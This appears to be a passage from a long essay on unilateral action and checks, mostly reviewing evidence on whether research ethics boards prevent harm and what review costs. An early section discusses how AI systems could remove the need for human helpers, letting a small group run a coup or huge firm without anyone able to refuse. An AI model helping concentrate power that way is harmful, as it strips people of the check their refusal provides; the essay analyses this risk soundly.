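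Some people doubt that acting alone is usually a curse. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good against the wishes of those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history may not favour conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would be wrong. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that other pressures may have held people back so strongly in the past that the curse merely offset them.

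That second reply makes the history a less reliable guide to the future. According to the essay, the most important restraint on people who act alone is the difficulty of working out better ways of doing things. AI agents reduce that difficulty. If it used to limit the number of rash acts, the historical record will make acting alone look safer than it soon will be.

### Needing other people's help

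People whose help a harmful act requires can also block it by refusing, even if nobody gave them the formal job of approving it. A fraud that needs an accountant, for example, cannot go ahead if no accountant will take part. Several writers on AI argue that rulers and executives behave better because they need such people, and that AI could remove that need.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to states. Governments depend on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people who might refuse an order. The paper cites "rentier states" as evidence that this dependence matters. These states are funded largely by oil revenue or similar income, so they need less from their citizens and can act more independently of them. If AI systems come to do most of the work and generate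 most of the tax revenue, other states could also come to depend less on their citizens.

*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) describes a wider set of "implicit guardrails". Employees can resign, refuse an instruction or tell a journalist, and a leader who has to work through layers of managers cannot keep a crime secret. One of Fisher's examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that anyone who wants to launch a coup or run a company the size of Amazon needs many willing people, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". Hadshar expects that limit to disappear if a small group can use AI systems to do the work.

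Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI flattens hierarchies in courts, universities, newspapers and similar bodies, and so removes points at which people reflect on a decision or argue about it. A clerk who has to draft an order may ask whether it is lawful, but if software drafts it, nobody below the person giving the order has a reason to read it.

Under the series model, needing help could be a strong restraint. If a plot requires fifty people and each has a 90% chance of going along with it, the chance that all fifty do so is only about 0.5%. But this calculation overstates the restraint, because a leader does not pick helpers at random and can replace those who refuse. One refusal stops the plot only if the person who refuses is hard to replace or tells somebody who can intervene. The helpers' obedience is also a common-cause failure, because they influence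 one another. A soldier who sees the rest of the unit obey is less likely to refuse.

Many people have helped cause harm when they could have refused. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to commit genocide. According to Fisher, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's population before a Vietnamese invasion defeated them. The regime needed, and found, many people to carry out those killings. In less extreme cases from medical research, staff kept the Tuskegee study going for decades, and many American doctors took part in the supposed thalidomide trials without keeping records.

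The need for help may still have limited these abuses, for instance by making them slower or harder to hide. Kulveit and colleagues argue that regimes which fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse because they rely on people. Eventual collapse is a much weaker protection than a refusal in advance, and it comes too late for the victims. The case that needing human cooperation restrains abuse rests on historical examples and theories of institutions, which do not show how often a refusal prevents an abuse.

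### Rulers and private individuals

These arguments are mostly about people who already hold power, such as presidents, generals and the heads of large companies. A ruler may control the courts and agencies that are supposed to refuse permission, so the remaining restraint comes from subordinates. Someone who wants to run an unapproved drug trial in a garage has no subordinates, but the police, the licensing board or the neighbours could intervene.

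The number of helpers also differs. Taking over a country has required thousands of people, which gives many people a chance to stop it by refusing. A private experiment may have needed only a doctor to write a prescription and a laboratory to analyse samples. Replacing them with software removes two chances of refusal, which may have offered little protection if the laboratory never asked what the samples were for.

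Claims about restraint on rulers and claims about restraint on private individuals therefore need separate evidence. We can't learn from the behaviour of oil states whether a pharmacist's questions prevent poisonings. Nor would finding that ethics boards catch most dangerous studies help us predict whether soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. The evidence on ethics boards, licences and permits concerns private individuals and ordinary organisations.

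A government that decides who may publish, experiment or build can protect the public from reckless individuals, but it can also use that power against its critics. Hadshar sees this problem in government oversight of AI companies, which could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs. A rule against all unilateral action would also have stopped Ellsberg, who could act as a check on the government only because he was able to make the Pentagon Papers public without his colleagues' agreement.

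### When many vetoes block good projects

Requiring several independent approvals also stops good projects, because the chances of passing each check multiply. A good project with a 90% chance of passing each check has a 73% chance of passing three, but only a 48% chance of passing seven and a 35% chance of passing ten. A long chain of checks can therefore block most good projects even if no single gatekeeper is unreasonable.

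The legal scholar Michael Heller called a related problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which too many people can exclude one another from a resource and it goes to waste. This is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which too many people can use a resource, such as shared pasture, and they ruin it. Heller's best-known example was Moscow in the early 1990s, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several bodies held rights over each shop, and a trader needed all of them to agree.

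Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project, because the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. If a hundred people can each veto a good project and each has a 1% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 63% chance that somebody will. They illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead. The same reasoning applies to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

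In the model, people veto projects because they honestly misjudge them. Real veto holders may have other motives, such as extracting a payment or keeping a competitor out of business. Such refusals are no more likely for dangerous projects than for safe ones, so they block good projects without making the rest any safer.

Most gatekeepers let applicants try again, so the losses are smaller than in the simple calculation. English ethics committees, for example, eventually approve nearly all the drug trials they first send back. A good project is more likely to win approval after repeated questions than to fail outright, so much of the loss is time and work. But some applicants give up, and applicants with a harmful project can improve its paperwork between attempts without making it safer.

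Removing one approval from a long chain may do little to help good projects. If a good project needs ten independent approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each, it has a 35% chance of going ahead. Abolishing one approval raises that chance to only 39%, while bypassing all ten raises it to 100%. But someone with a harmful project, who would have had almost no chance of passing ten independent checks, can bypass them too.

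## Evidence on whether ethics boards protect research participants

The calculations above assumed that a harmful project has a 30% chance of getting past any one check. Nobody has measured the real figure for ethics boards. Researchers have counted the boards' members, timed their decisions and compared their verdicts, but have rarely studied the research participants. There is good evidence that boards change the studies they review and often disagree with one another, but very little evidence of how many injuries they prevent.

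### What researchers have studied

Abbott and Grady's *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011) covered 43 studies of American boards. The studies showed that boards differ in how they apply the federal rules, how long they take and what they decide. Abbott and Grady concluded that data on the risks participants actually experience would help judge how well boards work.

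*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) searched more widely and found 198 papers, published between 1979 and 2014. None reported a controlled trial of ethics review, randomised or not. Most relied on surveys or administrative records, and 147 examined administrative processes. Only seven studied research participants. Sixteen papers discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either precisely enough to measure it. Only two papers followed anything over time. One of them traced projects that a British committee had approved between 1970 and 1978 and found that 43% had been completed and 20% abandoned, which doesn't show whether anyone was hurt.

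In *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*, Resnik (2015) argues that more studies of staffing, review times and consistency will not settle whether boards work unless they also collect data on participants' welfare and rights. No trial published since then appears to have compared what happens to participants with and without ethics review.

The closest evidence is a controlled study of a change to the review process. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) compared six English committees that had an "ethics officer" with 18 similar committees that did not. The officer read each application before the meeting and was supposed to discuss any problems with the applicant. The change had no statistically significant effect on how many applications the committees approved at first review,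 how many they sent back or how long they took. In 31% of cases the officer and the applicant had no contact before the meeting, so the study did not fully test the scheme. The study was not randomised, and it did not measure what happened to research participants.

The study had enough committees for a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of applications sent back. Finding no significant effect is therefore some evidence against one that large, but the study could easily have missed a fall from 70% to 65%. Nobody has run even this kind of test on whether ethics boards prevent injuries. The research record would look much the same whether boards prevented many injuries or none, so the lack of evidence that they work doesn't show that they don't.

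### Federal inspections and a fictitious device

Two US agencies inspect IRBs: the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), a small office within HHS. GAO analysed their inspections from fiscal years 2010 to 2021.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 (about 133 a year) | 88 (about 7 a year) |
| Routine inspections | 1,469 | 29 |
| Studies examined per inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
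| Inspections with adverse findings | 4% led to official action | 42% found that the board had broken the rules |

OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year, although the United States has about 2,300 boards. The two rates of adverse findings are not directly comparable, because the FDA figure counts only the most serious category. OHRP also inspects more thoroughly, sending eight to ten people who examine more studies and sit in on a board meeting. Even among its routine inspections, which did not start from a complaint, 52% found that the board had broken the rules.

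Many of the faults concerned paperwork. In the FDA's formal letters to boards, the most common were inadequate minutes and a lack of written procedures. The quality of a board's minutes does not show whether it caught the dangers in a study. Some of OHRP's findings related more directly to safety, such as boards approving consent forms that did not explain the risks properly, or approving research without enough information about its dangers. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that wants federal performance standards for boards, argues in its brief *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* that a board could pass an inspection while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk.

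According to GAO, neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people, although federal bodies had recommended such assessments since 1998. Officials revising the Common Rule considered making researchers report adverse events, meaning any medical problems that arise during a study, to a central federal database. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that these reports would be a valid measure of the boards' work.

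In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office tested the system by sending three independent ethics boards a plan for testing a made-up medical device on people. Independent boards belong to no research institution and charge for their reviews. One board approved the plan and the other two rejected it. The board that approved it agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

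GAO's test showed that a board could approve a trial of a device that didn't exist, but not how often boards make such mistakes. Even if GAO had picked the three boards at random, one approval out of three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

### Why participants' injuries are a poor gauge

GAO's 2023 report recommended that HHS bring experts together to find ways of measuring effectiveness. The federal webinar of October 2024, at which Holly Taylor named four outcomes of interest, was part of the response. According to the summary by OHRP and FDA, the speakers discussed four approaches:

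- monitoring studies after approval to see whether researchers follow the rules
- accreditation and peer review of boards
- asking participants about their experience
- examining the quality of boards' deliberations

Accreditation has the most data behind it, but the data consist of people's opinions. Nichelle Cobb of AAHRPP, the main US accrediting body, reported that 73% of respondents to a survey of accredited organisations thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. Of the 253 administrators surveyed, 103 replied, and all worked for organisations that had already paid for accreditation. Officials at both federal agencies told GAO that there is no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

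Peer reviewers can watch a board at work, which auditors cannot do from documents alone. Benjamin Mooso described a network founded by the University of California and Stanford in which staff from one board observe another's meetings and interview its members. He acknowledged that such a visit shows the board at only one point in time and leaves out the research participants.

Counting injured participants can make a board look better or worse than it is, though it seems a more direct measure. Luke Gelinas pointed out that chance plays a role in these injuries. Suppose a careful board oversees 2,000 participants, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious injury. The expected number of injuries is two, but there is about a 14% chance of four or more. If a careless board lets the risk double, the expected number is four, but there is about a 24% chance of two or fewer.

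The boards' caseloads also differ. A board that reviews early cancer trials will see more injuries and deaths than one that reviews questionnaires, even if it is much better at spotting danger. A board is also only one of several safeguards. A vigilant nurse may save a patient in a study that the board should have refused, and a researcher may injure someone by ignoring a plan that the board had made safe.

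Gelinas added that participants often cannot tell who is responsible for a bad experience. Someone who joins a trial without understanding it may have received a confusing form, which the board should have caught, or a poor explanation from the researcher, which the board never heard. A survey can still help if it asks about things the board controls, such as whether the form listed the risks. Only one of the 11 boards GAO interviewed said it surveyed participants. Nine collected some performance data, mostly on matters such as how many reviews they did and how long those took.

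### Oversight since 2025

The federal government has since lost many of the people who were working on GAO's question. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, in spring 2025 the Trump administration disbanded SACHRP, the committee that had proposed a definition of an effective board, and cut OHRP to about 10 people, compared with about 40 at full staffing. Mondaq, a legal news publisher, reported that SACHRP's March meeting had been cancelled. In April, *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)* (2025), a joint statement by four research ethics and accreditation organisations (AEREO, PRIM&R, AAHRPP and CARE-Q), urged the administration to protect and restore the office.

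OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July. She had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study parts of the revised Common Rule, according to *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025).

The office is also investigating fewer cases. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, which gives figures from its compliance division, shows ten active cases in the first quarter of fiscal year 2025 and two in the last. The next quarter had three, none of them routine. Over fiscal year 2025, institutions sent the office 967 reports of unexpected problems, serious rule-breaking and suspended studies, down from 1,145 the year before. The office also received 128 complaints about research on people. Reports of problems fell far less sharply than cases did, so the fall in cases is more likely due to a shortage of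 investigators than to a sudden improvement in research.

As of May 2026, GAO listed its recommendation on measuring effectiveness as partially addressed and had recorded no progress after June 2024. The FDA had calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it could manage. It planned to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, because they review about half of the clinical research it regulates, and to set no fixed timetable for other boards.

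### What boards change

Since boards refuse so few studies, they work mainly by asking for changes. In 2015, according to Dixon-Woods and colleagues, British committees eventually approved 99.9% of the applications they had sent back for revision. Many of the problems were minor. In one study the paper cites, 87% of applications not approved at first review had problems such as missing information, spelling mistakes, procedural breaches or documents that contradicted one another.

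Boards give much of their attention to consent forms and information sheets. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent one application to 12 British committees, and 11 asked for changes to the study documents. Ten questioned a passage in the leaflet for parents suggesting that babies outside the trial might face more risk than babies in it. One committee thought this could be considered coercive. No committee objected to collecting all the trial's data from electronic patient records.

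A better consent form protects people only if they read it, understand it and feel free to refuse, so it does not protect someone who joins because no other treatment is left. It also does not make the procedure safer. But informed consent is a right too, so it is worthwhile for a board to correct a misleading form even if every participant would have signed anyway.

SUPPORT, a trial in premature babies, shows how hard it can be to judge a board's work on consent. Twenty-two American hospitals and research centres randomly assigned babies to higher or lower oxygen levels between 2004 and 2009. Both levels were within the range that paediatric guidelines accepted. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the lower levels reduced an eye disease that can cause blindness but led to significantly more deaths. In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections found that the consent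 forms approved by the lead site's board did not describe all the reasonably foreseeable risks, including death and eye disease.

OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it decided what "reasonably foreseeable" should mean, and it was still finalising its guidance ten years later. A fuller form would have given parents a better chance to decline, but they still would not have known which oxygen level was safer, because doctors learned that from the trial. The American Academy of Pediatrics changed its guidelines as a result.

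### Different verdicts on the same study

If boards judged accurately, they would usually reach the same decision about the same study. Silverman and colleagues (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, tested this by comparing how 16 boards had reviewed the same protocol for their own hospitals. The protocol was for a trial of two ways to ventilate patients with acute lung injury. One board waived informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part.

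Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the regulations leave boards some discretion. The consent forms are harder to defend. Federal rules list the basic elements that a form must contain, so boards could have checked for them without any ethical insight, but only three of the 16 approved forms had them all. Six lacked one element and seven lacked two or more. The average form was also written at a level between the eleventh and twelfth grades, close to the end of American high school.

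The British experiment tested the committees' final verdicts. Researchers sent the same application to all 12 committees, whose members did not know that others were reviewing it. The proposed trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during a blood transfusion, and would enrol each baby unless a parent opted out. Nine committees approved it, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Two of those committees picked at random would have reached opposite verdicts 41% of the time.

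The study probably overstates how often committees disagree about ordinary applications, because Gale and colleagues deliberately included disputed features in theirs and refused to remove them. The committees were also volunteers, since only 27 of the 88 invited agreed to take part, and the researchers chose 12 of those. The committees disagreed about consent rather than the babies' safety, because doctors already used both ways of feeding.

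Laura Stark, who studied three IRBs at work, partly defended such differences at the 2024 webinar. Boards tend to follow their own past decisions, much as courts follow precedent, so two boards can disagree while each treats its own applicants consistently. That makes a board fairer to researchers, but participants gain nothing from a wrong precedent. Taylor warned against equating consistency with effectiveness. Sixteen boards could agree and all have overlooked the same danger. Having a single IRB review a multi-site study removes the disagreement but doesn't show which board was right.

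### Expertise and the death of Ellen Roche

A board can catch a hidden danger only if someone on it, or someone it consults, knows enough to recognise it. Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, found 38 studies of boards' membership and expertise. Only a minority reported that boards lacked the range of expertise they needed overall, but gaps appeared more often in specialised fields, such as research on children, mental health, neuroscience and data science. Non-scientist members tended to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest. Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence about which mix of members makes a board most effective.

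The people who run the boards are more confident. In *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Baugh, Bolcic‐Jankovic and colleagues (2025) surveyed 148 chairs and deputy chairs of IRBs at leading American medical schools and hospitals about early trials, in which researchers often give a drug to patients for the first time. Although 91% rated their board's weighing of risks and benefits as very good or excellent, 38% did not describe their board as "very prepared" to analyse the risks. Most of the others probably chose "mostly prepared", because the average score for preparedness was 13.1 out of 15. The survey measured confidence, and chairs may feel well prepared even when their board doesn't recognise a danger.

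The survey also found that about 73% of boards relied to a great extent on a brochure from the trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, while only 8% relied to that extent on outside experts. The FDA's permission to test a drug gave 91% at least some assurance that the balance of risks and benefits was favourable. A board that relies on the sponsor's evidence and the FDA's judgement may repeat any mistakes in them, which is the common-cause failure described earlier.

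Ellen Roche's death shows what can happen when an ethics board depends on the applicant's research. Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, worked at an asthma centre at Johns Hopkins University. In May 2001 she volunteered for a study there on how healthy lungs keep their airways open, in which she inhaled a chemical called hexamethonium. Her lungs failed, and she died on 2 June.

A Johns Hopkins IRB had approved the study. Doctors had once used hexamethonium to treat high blood pressure, but the FDA had not approved it for inhalation. The researcher looked for evidence of danger but missed reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. OHRP found that the board had not obtained enough information about whether the drug was safe to inhale, and that the consent form did not make clear that this use was experimental. The researcher also did not promptly tell the board that an earlier volunteer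 had developed a cough. In July OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins for several days.

This false approval led to a death at one of the richest research universities in the country. The board failed because its reviewers judged the risk on the evidence the applicant had found. They had the legal power to stop the study and could have asked a librarian or a toxicologist to repeat the search. One death cannot show how often boards fail.

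### Cases in which a board prevented harm

Cases where a board clearly prevented an injury are much harder to document than cases where it failed to. A refused study has no victims for a journalist to find, and the paperwork usually stays in the board's files. Even if a board required an extra blood test and nobody fell ill, the participants might have been fine without it.

A convincing case of an ethics board protecting participants would need evidence that the board identified a particular danger, that the researcher would otherwise have gone ahead, and that the danger was real. Frances Kelsey's delay of thalidomide comes close, but she worked for a drug regulator and had not predicted the deformities. The equivalent for an ethics board would be a study that hurt people after one board had refused it and another had approved it.

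The two boards that rejected GAO's fictitious device come closest to such a case in the evidence above. They didn't protect anybody, because there was no device, but they would also have rejected a real applicant with the same plan. The changes the Israeli military board demanded to protect soldiers from pressure are also encouraging, though nobody knows how many soldiers would otherwise have joined a study against their will.

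The shortage of recorded successes is weak evidence against ethics boards, because even if they prevented a hundred serious injuries a year, there might be no record of them. A year without reported harm doesn't prove that boards work either, since most studies would hurt nobody even without a board.

### Why research before and after 1974 cannot settle it

In 1974, the National Research Act required many US institutions to have institutional review boards (IRBs), which seems to offer a natural test of whether the boards protect participants. If research became much safer afterwards, the boards might be the reason.

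One difficulty is that ethics review began before 1974. SACHRP traces it to 1953, when the clinical research centre at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines to protect research subjects. The policy was extended to NIH-funded institutions in 1966 and became a regulation for the whole health department in 1974. Many studies had therefore gone through some form of review before 1974, and many privately funded studies still did not need it afterwards.

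A fall in deaths after ethics boards were introduced could have come from other changes in the same period. Following thalidomide, drug companies had to tell the FDA about their plans before testing a drug on people. The Tuskegee scandal made researchers and patients warier, and probably would have done so even if Congress had never required ethics boards. Doctors also became better at rescuing patients when something went wrong.

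Injury records from before and after 1974 are also hard to compare. Researchers before 1974 had fewer duties to report injuries, so the number of known injuries could rise after a reform even as research became safer. And because Congress acted in response to an exceptional scandal, the years after it would usually look better than the years before, whether or not the new law had any effect.

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed research today has similar weaknesses. Private individuals who experiment without a board differ from university researchers in training, equipment and the risks they take. If their participants suffered more injuries, the lack of a board might be only part of the reason.

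### Studies that could measure the effect

Resnik proposes two kinds of study that would measure effectiveness directly. In a randomised controlled trial, projects are randomly assigned to different kinds of review, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In a prospective cohort study, researchers choose the groups in advance, follow the participants over time and record what happens to them. Either study would have to measure people's welfare or rights, not just the boards' procedures.

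A randomised trial could measure the value of better review by giving every drug study the usual review and assigning a random half to an additional check, such as a specialist's search of the older literature for dangers. Researchers could not lawfully exempt ordinary drug studies from review, but they could measure the value of having any review by offering it free to a random half of projects that the law does not cover, such as low-risk studies by citizen scientists.

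Serious injuries are too rare for a small trial to show whether the additional check prevents them. If the check halved the risk from 1 in 1,000 participants to 1 in 2,000, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if injuries clustered within particular studies. A more practical trial could measure more common outcomes, such as whether participants can correctly name the main risks a week after signing the consent form, whether anyone took part without valid consent, and whether independent doctors judge that better planning would have prevented a complication. The doctors should not know which studies had the additional check.

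A cohort study would be easier to arrange, because researchers could follow participants in projects that different boards had already reviewed. But hospitals with careful boards may also have careful doctors, so even a large difference in injuries might not be due to the boards. Comparing studies of the same treatment in similar patients would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Submitting protocols with planted flaws would be a quicker test. GAO lists mock protocols as a possible way to examine boards, and its fictitious device was a crude version of one. A fuller experiment would use pairs of realistic protocols, identical except that one contained a serious hidden danger, such as two drugs that should never be taken together. Each board would receive one version at random, without knowing that it was a test. The rate of false approvals would be the share of dangerous versions that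 boards approved unchanged, and the rate of false refusals would be the share of sound versions that they refused.

The British experiment, which the Health Research Authority helped to arrange, shows that this is feasible. Four committee coordinators noticed the duplicate applications, but the Authority told them about the study in confidence and the committee members remained unaware. Recruitment would be the main obstacle, since boards that expect to do badly have good reason to decline. A funder or regulator could solve this by requiring boards to accept occasional test protocols as a condition of registration.

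Such a test could replace the invented 30% with measured figures for particular kinds of danger. It would miss reckless plans that researchers abandon because they know a board will read them, and harm done by researchers who depart from their approved plans. To find these, someone would have to ask researchers what they decided not to propose, and visit studies after they had begun.

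## What ethics review costs in time, money and research not done

Even an exact count of the injuries that ethics boards prevent would not show whether the boards do more good than harm, because review also has drawbacks. Institutions pay to run the boards, and researchers spend time on applications. Review delays studies and makes some of them worse, and some researchers give up on an idea before applying. The money and working hours are the easiest to count, but delay and lost research may matter far more, since they can leave patients without a treatment that would have saved them.

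### Staff time and money

A university's budget for its ethics board can leave out the time that unpaid members spend on reviews. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes that American university boards at first depended on unpaid faculty volunteers. A cardiologist who volunteers to read protocols for an afternoon adds nothing to the board's budget, but has one less afternoon for patients or laboratory work. *Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* noted that formal economic analysis had been largely absent from the debate over the costs of review. It estimated the cost of each board action in an eight-site study of substance abuse treatment.

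*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green and colleagues, 2006) describes a study that observed care at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and needed ethics approval at each one. Getting those approvals took about 4,680 staff hours, or about 109 per clinic. Spread over the 19 months it took, that is roughly one and a half full-time jobs. If staff time costs $50 an hour, the approvals cost $234,000, or about $5,400 per clinic.

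Little of that work seems to have made anyone safer. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. Only 12% of the sites required a substantive or procedural change, and most resubmissions were to edit the wording of the consent form. But the total is a poor guide to the cost of a study at one university, and a single IRB would now review most American studies of this kind for all their sites. For research in general, Simon Whitney, a doctor, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, cite scattered data suggesting that compliance can take up to 15% of a research budget.

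Silberman and Kahn (2011) searched for all the primary data on what IRB review costs and found 52 studies. They counted a cost as a burden only if it added nothing to participants' protection, so time spent reformatting a form would count, but time spent explaining a risk more clearly would not. They concluded that review does impose a burden, but that the evidence was too limited to estimate its size or to guide reform. The exception was research at several centres, where they found that separate review by local boards was likely to be burdensome. Boards that received identical protocols sometimes demanded conflicting changes.

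### How long review takes

Extra checks can lengthen a review without measurably improving the research. Selker, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research*, followed ten American academic health centres that agreed to add or improve committees that check a study's scientific quality, usually before the IRB sees it. Excluding the time researchers took to respond, the median IRB review rose from 24 days in the six months before the change to 30 days in the six months after. About 40% of protocols completed review within 22 days in both periods, so the slowdown affected the harder cases.

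Independent reviewers scored 120 of the protocols without knowing which period they came from, and found no significant difference in quality. This is weak evidence against the committees, because more than 70% of the scored protocols came from two centres where researchers could ignore the committee's comments. The study also had no comparison group, so something other than the new committees may have caused the six extra days.

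Other figures suggest that the board itself often accounts for about a month of the wait. The UK median given earlier was about four weeks, and the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) gives 21 to 28 days for Australia. Reviews can take much longer if researchers have to revise their applications. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales averaged 77 days in review in 2012, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers.

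The total wait before a drug trial in the United States is often longer, but ethics boards cause only part of it. According to HHS's *Operation Trialblazer*, an application to test a new drug on people takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, and IRB approval and contract negotiations can then add more time. Clinical Leader puts this extra time at up to 13 months but doesn't separate out the boards' share. According to Selker and colleagues, preparing a study to open takes 90 to 120 days or more, including contracts, budgets and ethics review.

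If an ethics review takes 60 days and a hospital's lawyers need 120 days to agree a contract over the same period, cutting the review to 10 days would not bring the trial forward. If the lawyers wait for ethics approval before they begin, each day of review delays the trial by a day. *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials*, published by Relias Media, points out that people who expect contracts to take months have no reason to hurry the ethics review. A long review on such a trial may therefore result from delay elsewhere.

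Delays can also add up. Developers usually test a new drug in three phases, each with its own review. If each review holds up the work by 40 days, the treatment reaches patients 120 days later.

### Research that changes or never happens

A board can make a study less useful by changing it. For example, three British committees objected to opt-out consent in the feeding trial in premature babies described earlier. Asking every parent to opt in would probably have enrolled fewer babies, and the families who agreed might have differed from those who did not. The trial would have taken longer and given a less reliable answer about premature babies in general. The committees may still have been right, since parents have an interest in deciding for themselves.

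Studies that nobody proposes are harder to trace. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* asks how many trials never took place because IRBs discouraged them, but no register records these trials. *The Costs of Ethics Creep* (2026) says that researchers have seldom examined how IRBs affect knowledge in the social and behavioural sciences. It treats the boards as organisations with bureaucratic incentives to impose burdens on other people. This plausibly explains why boards might ask for too much, since the researcher does the extra work and the board gets the blame if something goes wrong.

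Ethics review may especially discourage students, because they have little time and no staff to handle the forms. Pulchny, Gallagher-Mackay and Robson (2026) report that students described delays, emotional strain and a loss of academic motivation, and thought review boards cared more about institutional liability than about ethics. A student with eight months to finish a thesis could reasonably choose a topic that needs no approval.

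An abandoned study is a loss only if it would have been worth doing. Researchers also drop studies because of their own ethical doubts, as in the schizophrenia survey, so a count of abandoned projects would include both research that boards wrongly discouraged and research that nobody should have done.

### The Keystone checklist

In 2007 the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) objected to the Keystone project, which had reduced infections in intensive care. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University had led the project, in which more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, adopted five precautions for using catheters in large veins, including washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine and removing catheters that were no longer necessary. The average rate of bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

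The Johns Hopkins IRB had treated the project as exempt from full review. After a complaint, OHRP decided that the project was research on people, because the team was systematically collecting data to learn whether the programme worked, and should have had proper review. Johns Hopkins then stopped collecting the data. After public criticism, OHRP announced in February 2008 that hospitals could keep using the checklist, since its only purpose was now to improve care. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

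Whitney, in a commentary in *Pediatrics*, cites the argument that the interruption might have led to deaths if it had continued. But hospital staff can wash their hands without an ethics board's permission, so the number of deaths would have depended on how much the hospitals relied on the shared programme and its data. Researchers measured the fall in infections by comparing the same units before and after the change, so other improvements in care may explain part of it.

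A federal ruling on what counted as research interrupted the project years after the local board had let it begin without delay. The case may still have made other boards slower, because they now know that a federal office may later overrule them if they exempt a low-risk project.

### Estimating the deaths caused by delay

When a trial shows that a treatment saves lives, getting the result earlier would usually have saved more. Whitney makes this point about SUPPORT, the trial of oxygen levels in premature babies. While it was delayed, doctors kept treating babies without knowing which oxygen level was safer.

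In 2011, Whitney and Schneider proposed a way to quantify such losses. Their example was ISIS-2, a 1980s trial that tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in heart attack patients. Taking both drugs cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over five weeks by 42%. The trial recruited about 17,200 people in 16 countries, including 6,000 in Britain but only 400 in the United States. British doctors could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form.

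The method multiplies four numbers:

lives lost = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment

Whitney and Schneider estimated that 19,633 American patients a month were eligible, that treatment lowered their risk of death by 5.6 percentage points, and that use rose by 75 percentage points after the trial. They put the delay at eight months, which is how much sooner the trial would have finished if the United States had recruited as many patients a month as Britain. Multiplying these rounded figures gives about 6,600 deaths, and their published total is 6,538.

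The multiplication works even though doctors adopt a new treatment gradually. If the result arrives eight months late, every later stage of adoption happens eight months late. The total loss over the years equals eight months of benefit at the eventual level of use.

The answer depends heavily on the length of the delay, which nobody observed directly. ISIS-2's investigators conservatively estimated it at six months, for which the formula gives about 4,900 deaths. If American doctors had recruited at the British rate per head of population, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, and the formula would give about 16,500 deaths. City Journal reports estimates from 3,600 to 10,000. All these estimates assume that the consent rules caused the gap in recruitment, which Whitney and Schneider considered plausible but could not prove. They also acknowledged that few trials find such a large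 benefit for such a common illness, and that a full analysis would have to count the lives that regulation saves.

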